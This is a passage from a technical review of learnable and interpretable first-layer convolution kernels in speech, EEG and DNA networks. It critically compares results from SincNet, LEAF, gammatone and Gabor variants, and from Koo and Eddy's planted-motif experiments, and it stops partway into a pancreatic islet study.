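As evidence that the trained kernels are meaningful, Ravanelli and Bengio (2018), in *Interpretable Convolutional Filters with SincNet*, add up the frequency responses of all 80 kernels in the speaker-identification network to show how well the whole layer covers each frequency. The sum has three clear peaks. The first is in the range of human pitch. The second is near 500 Hz, the average first formant of English vowels. The third, from 900 to 1,400 Hz, includes some second formants, such as that of /a/ at about 1,100 Hz. Free kernels were also more sensitive to low frequencies, but without clear formant peaks, and some of them had noisy responses or passed several bands at once.

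Ravanelli and Bengio judged this match by eye, as Niknazar and Mednick did with the sleep kernels, and showed no untrained kernels for comparison. Second formants range from below 1,000 Hz to above 2,000 Hz depending on the vowel, so a peak almost anywhere in that range would match some vowel.

The second experiment is more persuasive. Ravanelli and Bengio added strong noise between 2.0 and 2.5 kHz to the TIMIT recordings and trained both networks to recognise speech. By the end of training, the summed responses of both networks had a gap at those frequencies. SincNet's gap was visible after one hour of speech, when the free kernels had only begun to respond more strongly to lower frequencies. Because the experimenters chose the noisy band, the gap is good evidence that training adapted the layer to the recordings.

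Neither experiment shows what the network relies on, because the sum counts every kernel equally. Loweimi, Bell and Renals (2020), in *On the Robustness and Training Dynamics of Raw Waveform Models*, found that changes in the first layer's average response during training correlate strongly with changes in the network's error. But most parts of a network change quickly at first and slowly later, so this correlation is also weak evidence of what the network relies on.

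The sum is even less useful for explaining a single decision, because it is the same curve for every recording. If SincNet attributes a sentence to the wrong person, the peaks suggest that it had information about pitch and formants, but they do not show whether it confused the two voices because of similar pitch, similar vowels or the same background hum. LibriSpeech consists of audiobook recordings, and a reader often uses the same microphone throughout, so the network may partly have learned to recognise microphones. To test whether the network relies on pitch, an experimenter could silence the pitch kernels and check whether it then confuses speakers who differ mainly in pitch.

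*SincDPNet* (Chowdhury, Samui and Saha, 2026) presents a network that recognises seven kinds of bathroom sound, to monitor older people without a camera. The paper plots how strongly each kind activates each sinc kernel and compares this with the network's mistakes. Toilet flushes, showers and bathroom taps activate nearly the same kernels, and the network confuses some of them. Basin taps activate a distinct group, but the smallest version of the network recognised only 8% of them and labelled most of the rest as bathroom taps or showers. The later layers therefore failed to use a difference that the first layer had captured.

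Their network also labelled 68% of door sounds as a walker or crutch, but only 1% of walker and crutch sounds as a door. Frequency overlap is the same in both directions, so it cannot explain this difference. Chowdhury and colleagues think timing is the cause, because a crutch makes a series of knocks and any one of them can sound like a door. Across all pairs of sounds, the correlation between acoustic overlap and confusion was 0.39.

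### Other kernel shapes

A sinc kernel gives a band sharp edges, which the ear does not. Loweimi, Bell and Renals kept the wave and changed the envelope. Squaring the sinc function gives a triangular response, the shape that most fixed filter banks use. A gammatone envelope imitates the inner ear, and a bell-shaped one gives a Gabor function. These are the phone error rates on TIMIT, with the same layers above the kernels in every waveform network:

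| First layer | Phone error rate |
|---|---|
| None (fixed filter-bank input) | 18.5% |
| Free kernels | 18.2% |
| Sinc | 17.6% |
| Gammatone | 17.2% |
| Gaussian | 17.0% |
| Triangular (squared sinc) | 16.9% |

All three alternatives did slightly better than sinc kernels, but another table in the same paper gives 17.4% for sinc kernels with what appears to be the same set-up. Loweimi and colleagues suggest that the five layers above the kernels can compensate for a less suitable shape.

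The trained kernels partly matched what is known about hearing. Most had centre frequencies below 2,000 Hz, as on the mel scale, which spaces frequencies by perceived pitch. Gammatone kernels have an extra parameter, the order, which controls how gradually the envelope rises. It is usually set to 4 in models of the inner ear, and the trained kernels averaged 4.4, although individual ones ranged from 1.7 to 6.8. The learned bandwidths matched less well, because they varied irregularly from kernel to kernel, whereas those in a conventional filter bank grow steadily with frequency.

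A newer comparison suggests that the best choice depends on the amount of data. Loweimi, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Phonetic Error Analysis of Raw Waveform Acoustic Models*, combined three kinds of kernel with layers that process the whole sentence in both directions. They trained each network on TIMIT alone, and again after first training it on the larger Wall Street Journal collection:

| First layer | TIMIT alone | After training on more speech |
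|---|---|---|
| Free kernels | 15.8% | 12.3% |
| Sinc | 15.6% | 12.5% |
| Triangular | 15.3% | 12.6% |
| Best earlier system with a fixed filter bank | 14.1% | 13.1% |

The most constrained system did best with little data, but the order reversed completely with more. Chance could explain some of the small differences among the three learned layers, but the pattern fits the idea, familiar from the sleep networks, that constraints help most when data are scarce. Chowdhury and colleagues' results on bathroom sounds fit it loosely. They had little data, and their macro-F1 was 0.651 with sinc kernels and 0.615 with free ones, a gap smaller than the variation between training runs.

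### Wide-band kernels

SincNet's bands start out narrow and follow the mel scale, but many widen when the network is trained for speech recognition. *Low-Level Physiological Implications of End-to-End Learning of Speech Recognition* reports that after training on TIMIT, some kernels formed an ordinary filter bank while others covered large parts of the spectrum. Only 39 kernels in a layer of 128 were narrow and not redundant, compared with 24 in a layer of 30. Wide kernels appeared even when the layer had no surplus kernels.

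To find out whether the wide kernels were useful, the experimenters trained networks with fixed kernels in various combinations:

| Kernels | Trained? | Phone error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 16 wide | No | 18.6% |
| 30 narrow | No | 18.0% |
| 40 narrow | No | 18.3% |
| 30 narrow and 16 wide | No | 17.7% |
| 30 narrow and 16 wide | Yes | 17.5% |
| 30, all narrow at the start | Yes | 17.5% |

Adding wide kernels lowered the error rate, while adding more narrow ones did not, so the gain probably comes from the kernels' width rather than their number. But once training could adjust the kernels, starting with wide ones made no difference. Gaps of a few tenths of a point are also close to the variation Ravanelli and Bengio saw between training runs.

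The proposed explanation for why wide kernels help is that they make voiced sounds, such as vowels, stand out from noise. The components of a voiced sound at different frequencies rise and fall in step, so four components that each peak at 1 add up to 4. Four unrelated noise components of the same strength partly cancel and typically add up to about 2. Later layers would need exact timing to get the same effect by adding several narrow bands, and SincNet loses that timing when its next step keeps only the highest of every few neighbouring scores.

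If this explanation is right, preserving the timing should improve the network. Replacing the highest score with an average lowered the error rate from 17.5% to 17.1%, and postponing the reduction to a later layer lowered it to 16.8%. Some wide kernels still appeared, so the explanation may be incomplete.

No known structure in the inner ear acts as such a wide filter. The experimenters suggest that the brain may combine narrow bands later, in the midbrain, a hypothesis they leave for neuroscientists to test. The wide kernels are as readable as the narrow ones, since each still has two cut-offs, but they do not match the expert concept that inspired the layer. If they compensate for the way the network discards timing, they reflect the design of the next layer as much as they reflect speech.

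### IConNet's learnable windows

SincNet learns the frequency bands and keeps the window fixed. *Toward end-to-end interpretable convolutional neural networks for waveform signals* (Vu, Tran and colleagues, 2024) presents IConNet, which instead fixes the bands and learns the window. IConNet forms each window from a weighted sum of cosines and learns the weights. The Hamming window is the special case with a constant of 0.54 and a single cosine weighted 0.46.

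In emotion recognition tests on three speech collections, accuracy averaged 62% with fixed bands and learned windows, 59–60% with learned bands or with both learned, and about 54% with mel filter-bank features. On this task, at least, learning the shape of a band's response helped slightly more than learning its position.

But a learned window makes the cut-offs less informative, because it can reshape the response completely. In a second test, on heart sounds, Vu and colleagues found that the windows for bands above 2,000 Hz turned band-pass kernels into kernels that block a band. This was sensible, because the original recordings contained nothing at those frequencies and the resampled versions had only artefacts there. A reader who looked only at the cut-offs, however, would have concluded that the kernels let those frequencies through.

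Vu and colleagues also report that the kernels extracted information at around 643 ± 134 Hz, and present this as confirmation that the network finds the essential information. Yet earlier in the paper they say that the most important heart sounds lie between 10 and 400 Hz. The network may have found a useful signal that doctors overlook, or it may have used some peculiarity of the recordings. IConNet's kernels are readable enough to reveal this mismatch with expert knowledge, but plotting them cannot show which explanation is correct.

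### Sinc and free kernels in one network for brain signals

*Deep Riemannian Networks for end-to-end EEG decoding* (Wilson, Schirrmeister and colleagues, 2025) compared sinc and free kernels in a network that recognises movements from brain waves. The network filters the signal from each electrode and calculates a covariance matrix, a table of how strongly the filtered signals vary together. Later layers compress this table with methods suited to covariance matrices, then output a class such as left hand, right hand, feet or rest.

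The researchers changed the type of kernel and also whether all electrodes shared the same kernels or each had its own. Accuracy is averaged over networks with different numbers of kernels:

| | Sinc kernels | Free kernels |
|---|---|---|
| Same kernels for all electrodes | 91.3% | 88.3% |
| Separate kernels for each electrode | 93.2% | 94.6% |

Sinc kernels did better than free kernels when the electrodes shared them. When each electrode had its own kernels, the free version did better at every number of kernels from one to eight. The researchers had chosen the training settings using a sinc version of the network with separate kernels, so the tuning is unlikely to explain the free version's lead.

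Both versions favoured frequencies that neuroscientists associate with movement, with peaks at roughly 8–20, 20–35 and 65–90 Hz. But many free kernels passed two or more separate bands. At one electrode, for example, a single kernel passed both the lower bands and the highest one. A sinc kernel cannot do this, because its two cut-offs define only one band. Multi-band kernels were most common in the version with separate kernels, which was also the most accurate.

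Ravanelli and Bengio treated multi-band shapes in free kernels as a sign of poor learning. Here these shapes may be useful, since movement affects several bands at once. Wilson and colleagues call this only a correlation. They did not test whether removing the extra bands reduced accuracy, and they warn that a network does not necessarily use the frequencies its kernels select. They propose a sinc kernel with several bands, which would remain readable and could be used to test the idea directly.

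Free kernels have learned similar patterns from sound. *Open-Set Vessel Re-Identification from Underwater Ship-Radiated Noise* (2026) describes a network that identifies ships from recordings of their noise. Its kernels started as random values. After training, some passed single bands, with the longer kernels tuned to lower frequencies. Others responded to combs, which are series of regularly spaced frequencies. No single Gabor or sinc kernel can take that shape, although an acoustics expert could easily describe it. The experimenters did not train a constrained version for comparison, so it is unknown whether the combs help to identify ships.

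## Filter banks that stay close to their starting values

SincNet's kernels start out spaced along the mel scale, which is based on human hearing. If they are still near that scale after training, this may only mean that they barely moved. The match would be informative if kernels that started elsewhere ended up on the same scale.

*Learnable Frontends That Do Not Learn* (Anderson, Kinnunen and Harte, 2023) tested four ways of initialising Gabor kernels. Most kernels stayed near their starting values, and the best trained kernels came from an initialisation that was not based on human hearing. It is therefore doubtful that kernels stay near their starting values because those values are the best ones. The same doubt applies to a 2026 brain-signal network whose kernels remained in known rhythm bands, because its formula limits how far they can move.

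### The mel scale and LEAF

A step from 100 to 200 Hz sounds much larger than one from 4,000 to 4,100 Hz. The mel scale expresses this by converting a frequency f into units called mels. In its most common version, the formula is

m = 2595 · log₁₀(1 + f/700)

The lower step is then 133 mels and the upper one 24. A mel filter bank places its bands at equal steps in mels. With 40 bands between 60 and 7,800 Hz, neighbouring centres are about 50 Hz apart at the bottom and 460 Hz apart at the top. *MelT* (2026) reports that after four decades the mel filter bank is still the dominant audio front end, the stage that prepares sound for the rest of a network. Its link to hearing is weaker than its reputation suggests, since researchers have revised the mel scale several times and could not replicate the original listening experiments, as *LEAF* (Zeghidour, Teboul and colleagues, 2021) points out.

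Their own front end, LEAF, makes every stage of such a filter bank trainable. Its 40 Gabor kernels start at mel spacing, and each has two trainable numbers, its centre frequency and bandwidth. LEAF squares the kernels' outputs and smooths them over time. It then applies per-channel energy normalisation, which divides the energy in each band by its recent average and compresses the result. As a result, a steady hum gives about the same value at any volume, while a sudden sound stands out.

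Across eight tasks, from birdsong detection to language identification, LEAF averaged 76.9% accuracy, compared with 73.9% for a fixed mel filter bank followed by a logarithm. But a fixed mel filter bank with energy normalisation reached 76.4%, so the trained kernels account for little of the gain.

Zeghidour and colleagues found that the kernels had not moved far from the mel scale, and took this as a sign that the scale is "a strong initialization". However, free kernels that began as a copy of a similar Gabor bank ended up scattered across the frequency range, with spiky responses. This may have been overfitting, but it shows that training could move kernels off the mel scale when no formula constrained them.

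In *What is Learnt by the LEArnable Front-end (LEAF)?*, Meng, Sethu and Ambikairajah (2024) compared LEAF before and after training on keyword spotting, emotion recognition and language identification. Only the energy normalisation had visibly changed. They inferred that the starting kernels "may be optimal". But all their kernels started on the mel scale, and kernels that were unable to move would also have looked unchanged. Their language identification result is also evidence against the inference, since training only the kernels and the smoothing raised accuracy from 91.7% to 95.1%. The same training made no clear difference on the other two tasks.

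### Four starting points and two tasks

Anderson and colleagues kept LEAF's Gabor kernels and energy normalisation, and varied where the 40 kernels began:

- Linear: equal steps in hertz, with the same bandwidth for every kernel.
- Mel.
- Bark: another scale based on human hearing.
- Random: random centre frequencies, sorted from low to high, with bandwidths wide enough to reach the neighbouring kernels. This start was deliberately poor.

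One task was to detect speech in noisy recordings, and the other was to identify 397 bird species. Most speech energy lies between 300 and 3,400 Hz, while birdsong extends from about 800 to 8,000 Hz. A front end that adapts to its task should therefore learn different kernels for each.

They measured how far each kernel moved with the Jensen-Shannon distance. A Gabor kernel's response across frequencies is a bell curve, and if its values add up to 1, it has the form of a probability distribution. With P for the curve before training, Q for the curve after training and M for the average of the two, the distance is

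D = √( ½ · Σ P·log₂(P/M) + ½ · Σ Q·log₂(Q/M) )

It is 0 for identical curves and 1 for curves that do not overlap. If a kernel shifts slightly and keeps its bandwidth, the distance is roughly the shift divided by the kernel's width at half height. A kernel 100 Hz wide that moves by 10 Hz has a distance of about 0.1, while one 1,000 Hz wide would have to move by 100 Hz. These are the averages over the 40 kernels:

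| Start | Movement, speech detection | Movement, bird species |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.07 | 0.43 |
| Bark | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Mel | 0.13 | 0.22 |
| Random | 0.23 | 0.51 |

In speech detection, the kernels typically moved by about a tenth of their width, or a quarter when initialized randomly. The bird kernels moved more, but only the randomly initialized ones changed their overall arrangement, which became more like the linear arrangement.

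Anderson and colleagues also trained versions with the kernels fixed at each start. In the results below, AUC is the chance that the system gives a higher score to a random moment of speech than to a random moment without speech:

| Start | Speech AUC, kernels fixed | Speech AUC, kernels trained | Bird accuracy, kernels fixed | Bird accuracy, kernels trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.839 | 0.858 | 71.6% | 73.4% |
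| Mel | 0.778 | 0.840 | 71.4% | 71.8% |
| Bark | 0.816 | 0.846 | 70.8% | 71.6% |
| Random | 0.765 | 0.759 | 68.1% | 71.5% |
| Standard mel features, without LEAF | 0.881 | – | 69.7% | – |

The linear start beat both hearing-based scales on both tasks, with and without training. The lead is small, and the table gives one figure per start and omits the variation between training runs, so the order of the top three is uncertain. By F1, another accuracy measure, the three were almost level in speech detection, at 0.862, 0.860 and 0.858. The random start's poor result in speech detection is harder to attribute to chance. The standard mel features, which involve no training, had the highest AUC of all.

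The linear and random kernels did not move towards the mel scale, as they should have if the mel kernels had stayed near their starting values because that scale is right for speech. Anderson and colleagues argue that successful training would have led to similar performance from all four sets of starting values. Instead, the random speech kernels stopped at a poor arrangement although better ones existed. Anderson and colleagues suspect that training gets stuck in local optima, which are settings that no small change improves even though a distant setting would be better.

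Another possibility is that the later layers work equally well with many different kernels. In *Exploring Filterbank Learning for Keyword Spotting*, López-Espejo, Tan and Jensen (2020) trained kernels modelled on the inner ear from both mel and linear starting values. The two resulting sets were rather different, but their accuracies were 95.1% and 95.2%, a difference well within the variation between runs. Removing seven of the 40 bands from an ordinary mel filter bank also had a negligible effect on accuracy, even though those bands covered about 1,600 to 2,600 Hz, the region that contributes most to human understanding of speech. If the remaining bands supply enough information, training puts little pressure on any kernel to move.

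This could explain the bird results, where the four trained versions differ by less than two points. It does not explain why the random speech kernels stayed close to their starting values even though this noticeably reduced accuracy, and neither explanation supports the mel scale.

### What can hold a kernel in place

One cause is the choice of units. López-Espejo and colleagues trained with Adam, a common optimisation method, at a learning rate of 0.001, so each training step changes a number by roughly 0.001 at most. A centre frequency in hertz would need about a thousand steps in the same direction to move by 1 Hz. They expressed it as a fraction of 8,000 Hz instead, so that one step can move it by up to about 8 Hz. LEAF also uses fractions, so units cannot explain why its centre frequencies stay close to their starting values.

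Frequencies are also hard to learn by gradient descent. Hayes, Saitis and Fazekas (2022), in *Sinusoidal Frequency Estimation by Gradient Descent*, explain that the error often has many local minima between a wrong frequency and the right one, and training can stop at any of them. They studied single waves, and the problem may be milder for LEAF because its kernels respond to whole bands.

*EEGminer* (Ludwig, Bakas and colleagues, 2021) describes a further difficulty with sinc kernels. Their bands have sharp edges, so a small shift in a cut-off changes the response only at that edge. The kernels' finite length softens the edges, which gives training some gradient to follow, but useful activity at 20 Hz still has little influence on a kernel that passes 8 to 13 Hz.

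### Fixed and adaptive alternatives

If trained kernels hardly leave the mel scale, it may not be worth training them. Schlüter and Gutenbrunner (2022), in *EfficientLEAF*, built a version of LEAF with 3% of its computing cost and compared both with a fixed mel filter bank:

| Task | LEAF | EfficientLEAF | Fixed mel filter bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken keywords | 95.1% | 95.2% | 95.1% |
| Language | 91.5% | 86.6% | 85.6% |
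| Emotion | 50.2% | 60.2% | 58.8% |
| Musical instrument | 69.2% | 71.7% | 72.1% |
| Musical pitch | 92.2% | 92.4% | 91.9% |
| Bird species, one-second excerpts | 42.3% | 42.9% | 39.9% |

They concluded that neither learnable front end consistently outperforms the fixed one. EfficientLEAF beat the fixed filter bank on five tasks, but often by no more than the variation between training runs. LEAF had a large lead in language identification, but on the validation recordings it scored 74.2%, against 79.8% for the fixed filter bank.

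Schlüter and Gutenbrunner also found that the kernels stayed near their starting values. When they raised the front end's learning rate, some of its parameters settled on new values, but accuracy fell.

Some recent designers no longer train the kernels' positions. In *Adaptive Per-Channel Energy Normalization Front-end for Robust Audio Signal Processing*, Meng, Sethu and colleagues (2025) freeze the kernels on the mel scale and train a small network to adjust the energy normalisation from moment to moment. Their front end identified 49.8% of speakers in clean recordings, compared with 41.3% for a completely fixed front end and 35.5% for one whose normalisation stayed the same after training.

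Zhang, Wickramasinghe and colleagues (2025), in *Should Audio Front-ends be Adaptive?*, fix the centre frequencies but adjust the kernels' bandwidths every 11 milliseconds, generally widening them when the sound is loud. Their front end beat LEAF on all eight datasets, for example by 64.8% to 51.2% on environmental sounds, but the comparison did not include a fixed mel filter bank. *BiEAR* (2026) applies similar control to a system that locates speakers, starting from another scale based on hearing.

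In these designs the kernels' positions are explicitly assumed, so nobody will mistake them for something the network discovered. But when the bandwidths change every 11 milliseconds, a single plot of the kernels no longer describes what the layer detects. An inspector who wants to know what it detects at a given moment would also need the bandwidths at that moment.

### A brain-signal network whose kernels cannot leave their bands

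In *PG-MCTFormer*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) present a network that uses brain waves to recognise whether a person is imagining moving their left hand, right hand, feet or tongue. Its first layer has 96 sinc kernels, of which a third start in the theta band (4–8 Hz), a third in the mu band (8–13 Hz) and a third in the beta band (13–30 Hz). Neuroscientists associate mu and beta waves in particular with movement. Yuan and colleagues report that the trained kernels stayed around their starting bands "rather than drifting toward arbitrary bands", and present this as evidence that the first layer is physiologically meaningful.

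But the kernels could not have drifted. Training adjusts a number ρ for each kernel, which determines the lower cut-off:

lower cut-off = starting value + 2 · tanh(ρ) Hz

Because tanh always lies between −1 and 1, the cut-off and the bandwidth can each move by at most 2 Hz. A kernel that starts at 8–13 Hz can end no lower than 6–9 Hz and no higher than 10–17 Hz, whatever the recordings contain.

Yuan and colleagues do not show the kernels before training, but their formula and kernel lengths make it possible to calculate the starting passbands. A passband here is the range in which the response stays above 71% of its peak. The last column gives the averages that they measured after training:

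| Group | Starting cut-offs | Calculated passband before training | Reported passband after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theta | 4–8 Hz | 3.3–8.7 Hz | 3.4–8.7 Hz |
| Mu | 8–13 Hz | 5.3–15.7 Hz | 5.7–15.9 Hz |
| Beta | 13–30 Hz | 12.5–30.5 Hz | 13.1–31.0 Hz |

The mu passband is much wider than the range between its cut-offs because the kernels are short. On average, training moved the edges by no more than about 0.6 Hz. Individual kernels may have moved further in opposite directions, since Yuan and colleagues mention some variety within each group.

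Small adjustments may still be useful. Accuracy was 83.3% with fixed kernels, 83.6% when they could move by up to 1 Hz, 85.1% with a limit of 2 Hz and 84.2% with 4 Hz. These figures come from the same test recordings as the headline result, so the best setting's lead may be partly luck. Free kernels reached 84.9%, only about six fewer correct answers in 2,592 trials than the sinc kernels. The frequencies the free kernels learned would be more informative than the sinc kernels' positions, but Yuan and colleagues do not report them. The free kernels in Wilson and colleagues' movement network are better evidence for the mu and beta rhythms, because they favoured similar frequencies without a formula confining them there.

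### A control that separates learning from staying put

A test of whether kernels learn from data must allow them to reach values that their starting values do not predict. SincNet passed such a test when Ravanelli and Bengio added noise at certain frequencies and its kernels developed a gap there. The kernels' starting values came from the mel scale, which has no gap at those frequencies.

Two earlier networks for brain signals show that neutral starting values are workable. *Sinc-based convolutional neural networks for EEG-BCI-based motor imagery classification* (Bria, Marrocco and Tortorella, 2021) uses the same recordings as PG-MCTFormer and draws the starting cut-offs of its sinc kernels at random. The network reached 75.4% accuracy, higher than the earlier methods it was compared with. The paper plots the trained kernels but not the starting ones, so readers cannot tell how far training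 moved them. Ludwig and colleagues start every kernel at 23 Hz with a bandwidth of 44 Hz, and training then narrows the bandwidth. Their kernels have smooth, bell-shaped responses, so every relevant frequency can influence them from the start. If many such kernels ended up near 10 Hz, training would have to be the cause.

PG-MCTFormer would be easy to test, because Yuan and colleagues have already measured how much the lower bands matter. With beta kernels alone, accuracy was 73.2%, about 12 points below the full network. An experimenter could start all 96 kernels in the beta band, remove the 2 Hz limit and train the network several times. If a group of kernels moved down to 8–13 Hz and accuracy rose towards 85%, the network would have learned to use the mu rhythm from the recordings. If the kernels stayed in the beta band and accuracy stayed near 73%, training would have failed to find frequencies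 that the network needs. If accuracy rose with kernels at other frequencies, the network would not need the experts' bands in particular.

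## Planted DNA motifs as a test of what first-layer kernels learn

Nobody knows in advance which kernels a sleep or speech network should learn, so it is hard to judge whether a trained kernel that resembles an expert's pattern is the right one. With DNA, a researcher can insert known motifs into randomly generated sequences, train a network to predict which motifs each sequence contains, and then compare the first-layer kernels with those motifs.

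Koo and Eddy (2019), in *Representation learning of genomic sequence motifs with convolutional neural networks*, ran this test on several networks. In one network, 98% of the kernels matched a planted motif, while in another that was almost as accurate, fewer than 1% did. About a quarter of the second network's kernels still matched some motif in a standard database. With real DNA, a researcher could easily have taken those matches as evidence that the network had learned the relevant biology.

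### From binding sites to a weight matrix

Cells control their genes partly through transcription factors, proteins that bind to short stretches of DNA. A transcription factor tolerates some variation in the sequence, so biologists describe its motif by counting letters. Suppose a protein has 20 known binding sites, and the third letter is G in 16 of them, A in two, C in one and T in one. The frequencies are 0.8, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.05. A position weight matrix compares each frequency with the 0.25 expected in random DNA:

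weight = log₂(frequency / 0.25)

This gives weights of 1.68 for G, −1.32 for A and −2.32 for C and T. The score of a stretch of DNA is the sum of the weights for its letters. A score of 10 means the stretch is 2¹⁰, or about 1,000, times as likely under the motif as in random DNA.

A weight matrix copied into a first-layer kernel would give exactly the same scores as the original matrix. Reading a motif from a trained kernel is less direct, because kernels with different weights can detect the same motif. Each position in a sequence holds one letter, so adding 1 to all four weights at one position raises every score by 1, and the network can cancel that rise elsewhere. Koo and Eddy therefore infer the motif from the sequences each kernel responds to. They take the kernel's best-scoring stretch from each test sequence, discard those below 70% of the highest possible score, align the rest and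 count the letters at each position.

The usual reference collection is JASPAR, an open database that began in 2004. Its core collection contains 2,633 motifs, 1,019 of them for vertebrates (Ovek Baydar, Rauluseviciute and colleagues, 2025, *JASPAR 2026*). The curators add a motif to this collection only if independent evidence supports it. The format has a weakness, which the curators point out and which a single kernel shares. It treats each position as contributing to binding independently, although neighbouring letters can affect each other.

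### How Tomtom decides what counts as a match

Researchers usually compare kernels with JASPAR using Tomtom, a program described in *Quantifying similarity between motifs* (Gupta, Stamatoyannopoulos and colleagues, 2007). A kernel may hold a motif shifted by a few letters, or as it reads on the opposite DNA strand, where TGAC becomes GTCA. Tomtom therefore tries every overlap on both strands. For each overlap, it adds up the similarities between paired columns and calculates a p-value, the probability of a score at least that high by chance.

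It then keeps the lowest p-value, p, and corrects it twice. With N possible alignments, the first correction gives 1 − (1 − p)^N. The second multiplies this by the number of motifs in the database to give the E-value, the number of equally good matches expected by chance.

These corrections are large. A 19-letter kernel and a 10-letter motif can overlap in 28 ways on each strand, or 56 in total. If the best alignment has a p-value of 0.001, the first correction raises it to 0.054. In a search of 1,019 vertebrate motifs, the E-value is then about 55, so the match is not significant. Koo and Eddy accepted only matches with an E-value of at most 0.1.

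Others use looser thresholds. *WTKO-CNN* (2026) describes a network that compares accessible DNA in normal cells and in cells that lack a particular gene. It names the network's kernels after vertebrate motifs in JASPAR that match them with a p-value below 0.05. Without a correction for the size of the database, a random kernel would match about 44 of the 879 vertebrate motifs in JASPAR in 2024.

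### Twelve planted motifs

Koo and Eddy chose the motifs of 12 transcription factors from JASPAR. They generated 25,000 random sequences of 200 letters and planted one to five motifs in each. The network had to give 12 yes/no answers, one for each transcription factor.

All the main networks had 30 free kernels in the first layer, each 19 letters wide, and 128 kernels in the second layer, each five steps wide. They differed in pooling, the step that divides a kernel's scores into blocks and keeps only the highest score in each. Block size after the first layer ranged from one position (no pooling) to 100. Koo and Eddy adjusted the pooling after the second layer so that the final layers always received the same number of inputs.

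The results are averages over five training runs. AUC is again the chance of scoring a positive example above a negative one:

| Block size after first layer | AUC | Kernels matching any JASPAR motif | Kernels matching a planted motif |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.972 | 24.0% | 0.7% |
| 2 | 0.966 | 24.0% | 0.7% |
| 4 | 0.955 | 45.3% | 12.7% |
| 10 | 0.964 | 98.7% | 97.3% |
| 25 | 0.973 | 98.7% | 98.0% |
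| 50 | 0.961 | 93.3% | 92.0% |
| 100 | 0.958 | 88.7% | 88.0% |

The five networks with blocks of two had 150 first-layer kernels in total. Of these, 36 matched a motif in JASPAR, but only one matched a motif that Koo and Eddy had planted. A researcher who did not know which motifs were planted could have named 36 kernels after transcription factors, and 35 of those names would have been irrelevant to the task.

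An E-value threshold of 0.1 should produce at most about 15 matches among 150 random kernels, so chance alone does not explain all 36. The kernels had probably learned fragments of the planted motifs, and short fragments resemble parts of many other motifs. Some resemblance is easy to find, as it is between untrained Gabor kernels and brain waves.

The AUC is 0.966 with blocks of two and 0.973 with blocks of 25, so a designer who chose between them by AUC alone would not learn that the first layer is unreadable in one network and almost entirely readable in the other.

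### Why coarse pooling produces whole motifs

Koo and Eddy explain the result with two kernels that have each learned half a motif, CAC and GTG. The network has to distinguish three patterns: CACGTG, GTGCAC, and CAC followed by GTG after a gap of any three letters. Suppose each pattern begins at the first position, and a 1 means that a kernel has found its fragment in that block:

| Pattern | CAC kernel, blocks of 3 | GTG kernel, blocks of 3 | Both kernels, one block of 20 |
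|---|---|---|---|
| CACGTG | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0 | 1 and 1 |
| GTGCAC | 0, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1 and 1 |
| CAC, gap, GTG | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1 | 1 and 1 |

With blocks of three, a second-layer kernel can recognise each pattern from the order and spacing of the fragments, but a block of 20 makes all three patterns look the same to the second layer.

If the second layer can join motif fragments, the network becomes accurate while the first-layer kernels still hold only fragments, and little error remains to change those kernels. Otherwise, the error stays high until the first-layer kernels learn whole motifs.

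Koo and Eddy tested this explanation by changing other parts of the network:

| Network | AUC | Kernels matching a planted motif |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks of 2 | 0.966 | 0.7% |
| Blocks of 2, second-layer kernels only one step wide | 0.969 | 74.7% |
| Overlapping blocks of 50, starting every 2 positions | 0.921 | 89.3% |
| Blocks of 2, first-layer kernels 3 letters wide | 0.968 | 0% |
| Blocks of 50, first-layer kernels 3 letters wide | 0.648 | 0% |

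When the second-layer kernel was one step wide, it could not combine neighbouring blocks, and the first layer learned whole motifs despite fine pooling. Overlapping blocks gave the second layer as many inputs as blocks of two but blurred the positions, and the first layer again learned whole motifs. Both results support the explanation. Three-letter kernels are too short to hold most of the planted motifs. With fine pooling, the network still reached an AUC of 0.968 by assembling the motifs in later layers, but with coarse pooling it did little better than guessing.

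Whole motifs can also appear in deeper layers. In the network without pooling after the first layer, 84.7% of the second-layer kernels matched a planted motif. When Koo and Eddy inserted another layer before the pooling, the whole motifs appeared in the third layer instead, where 89.1% of the kernels matched.

Koo and Eddy did not remove any kernels, so their experiment measures how well the kernels match the planted motifs, not how much the network relies on them. The failure of the three-letter kernels suggests that a coarsely pooled network has to rely on its first layer for whole motifs, because the later layers cannot obtain them otherwise, but it does not show which kernels matter.

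### Surplus kernels and real DNA

With blocks of 25, Koo and Eddy increased the number of first-layer kernels from 30 to 60, 90 and 120. The share that matched a planted motif fell from 98.0% to 96.0%, 90.9% and 88.7%, and the average number of unmatched kernels rose from less than one per network to about 14. Koo and Eddy think that kernels whose random starting weights are close to a motif learn it first, and that the rest receive little training once the network is accurate. An unmatched kernel may therefore be undertrained, and a biologist could mistake it for an unknown motif.

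The number of kernels devoted to a motif also doesn't show how important the motif is. Koo and Eddy drew the 12 transcription factors with equal probability, yet some motifs occupied more kernels than others. They attribute this to how easily training finds each motif from a random initialization.

They repeated the experiment on human DNA, using about 294,000 sequences of 1,000 letters in which laboratory experiments had detected at least one of the same 12 transcription factors. Here they counted a match as relevant if it was to the known motif of one of these proteins:

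| Block size after first layer | AUC | Kernels matching any JASPAR motif | Kernels matching a relevant motif |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.918 | 22.7% | 2.0% |
| 2 | 0.911 | 33.3% | 10.7% |
| 4 | 0.907 | 75.3% | 50.7% |
| 25 | 0.903 | 93.3% | 74.7% |

The pattern is the same in real DNA, but there is no complete list of the motifs that kernels should learn. A kernel that matches some other motif may be detecting the binding site of a protein that often binds nearby.

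Networks with readable kernels were also somewhat less accurate on real DNA. Koo and Eddy suggest that real DNA contains more kinds of pattern than 30 whole-motif kernels can hold, whereas fragments can be combined in many ways. With 120 kernels, the network with blocks of 25 reached an AUC of 0.920, slightly above the network without pooling, which had only 30 kernels. They do not report a 120-kernel network without pooling, so the loss of accuracy at equal size is unknown. Their match rates for the larger networks on real DNA are identical to those on artificial DNA to three decimal places, including the error margins. This is probably a copying error, so only the accuracy figures for these networks are usable.

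### Unmatched kernels in a study of diabetes

In *Deep learning models predict regulatory variants in pancreatic islets*, Wesolowska-Andersen, Yu and colleagues (2020) faced the problem of unmatched kernels on a large scale. They trained 1,000 networks to predict 30 properties of the DNA in pancreatic islets, the clusters of cells that produce insulin. These properties included which regions are accessible to proteins. They then used the networks to look for genetic variants that contribute to type 2 diabetes.

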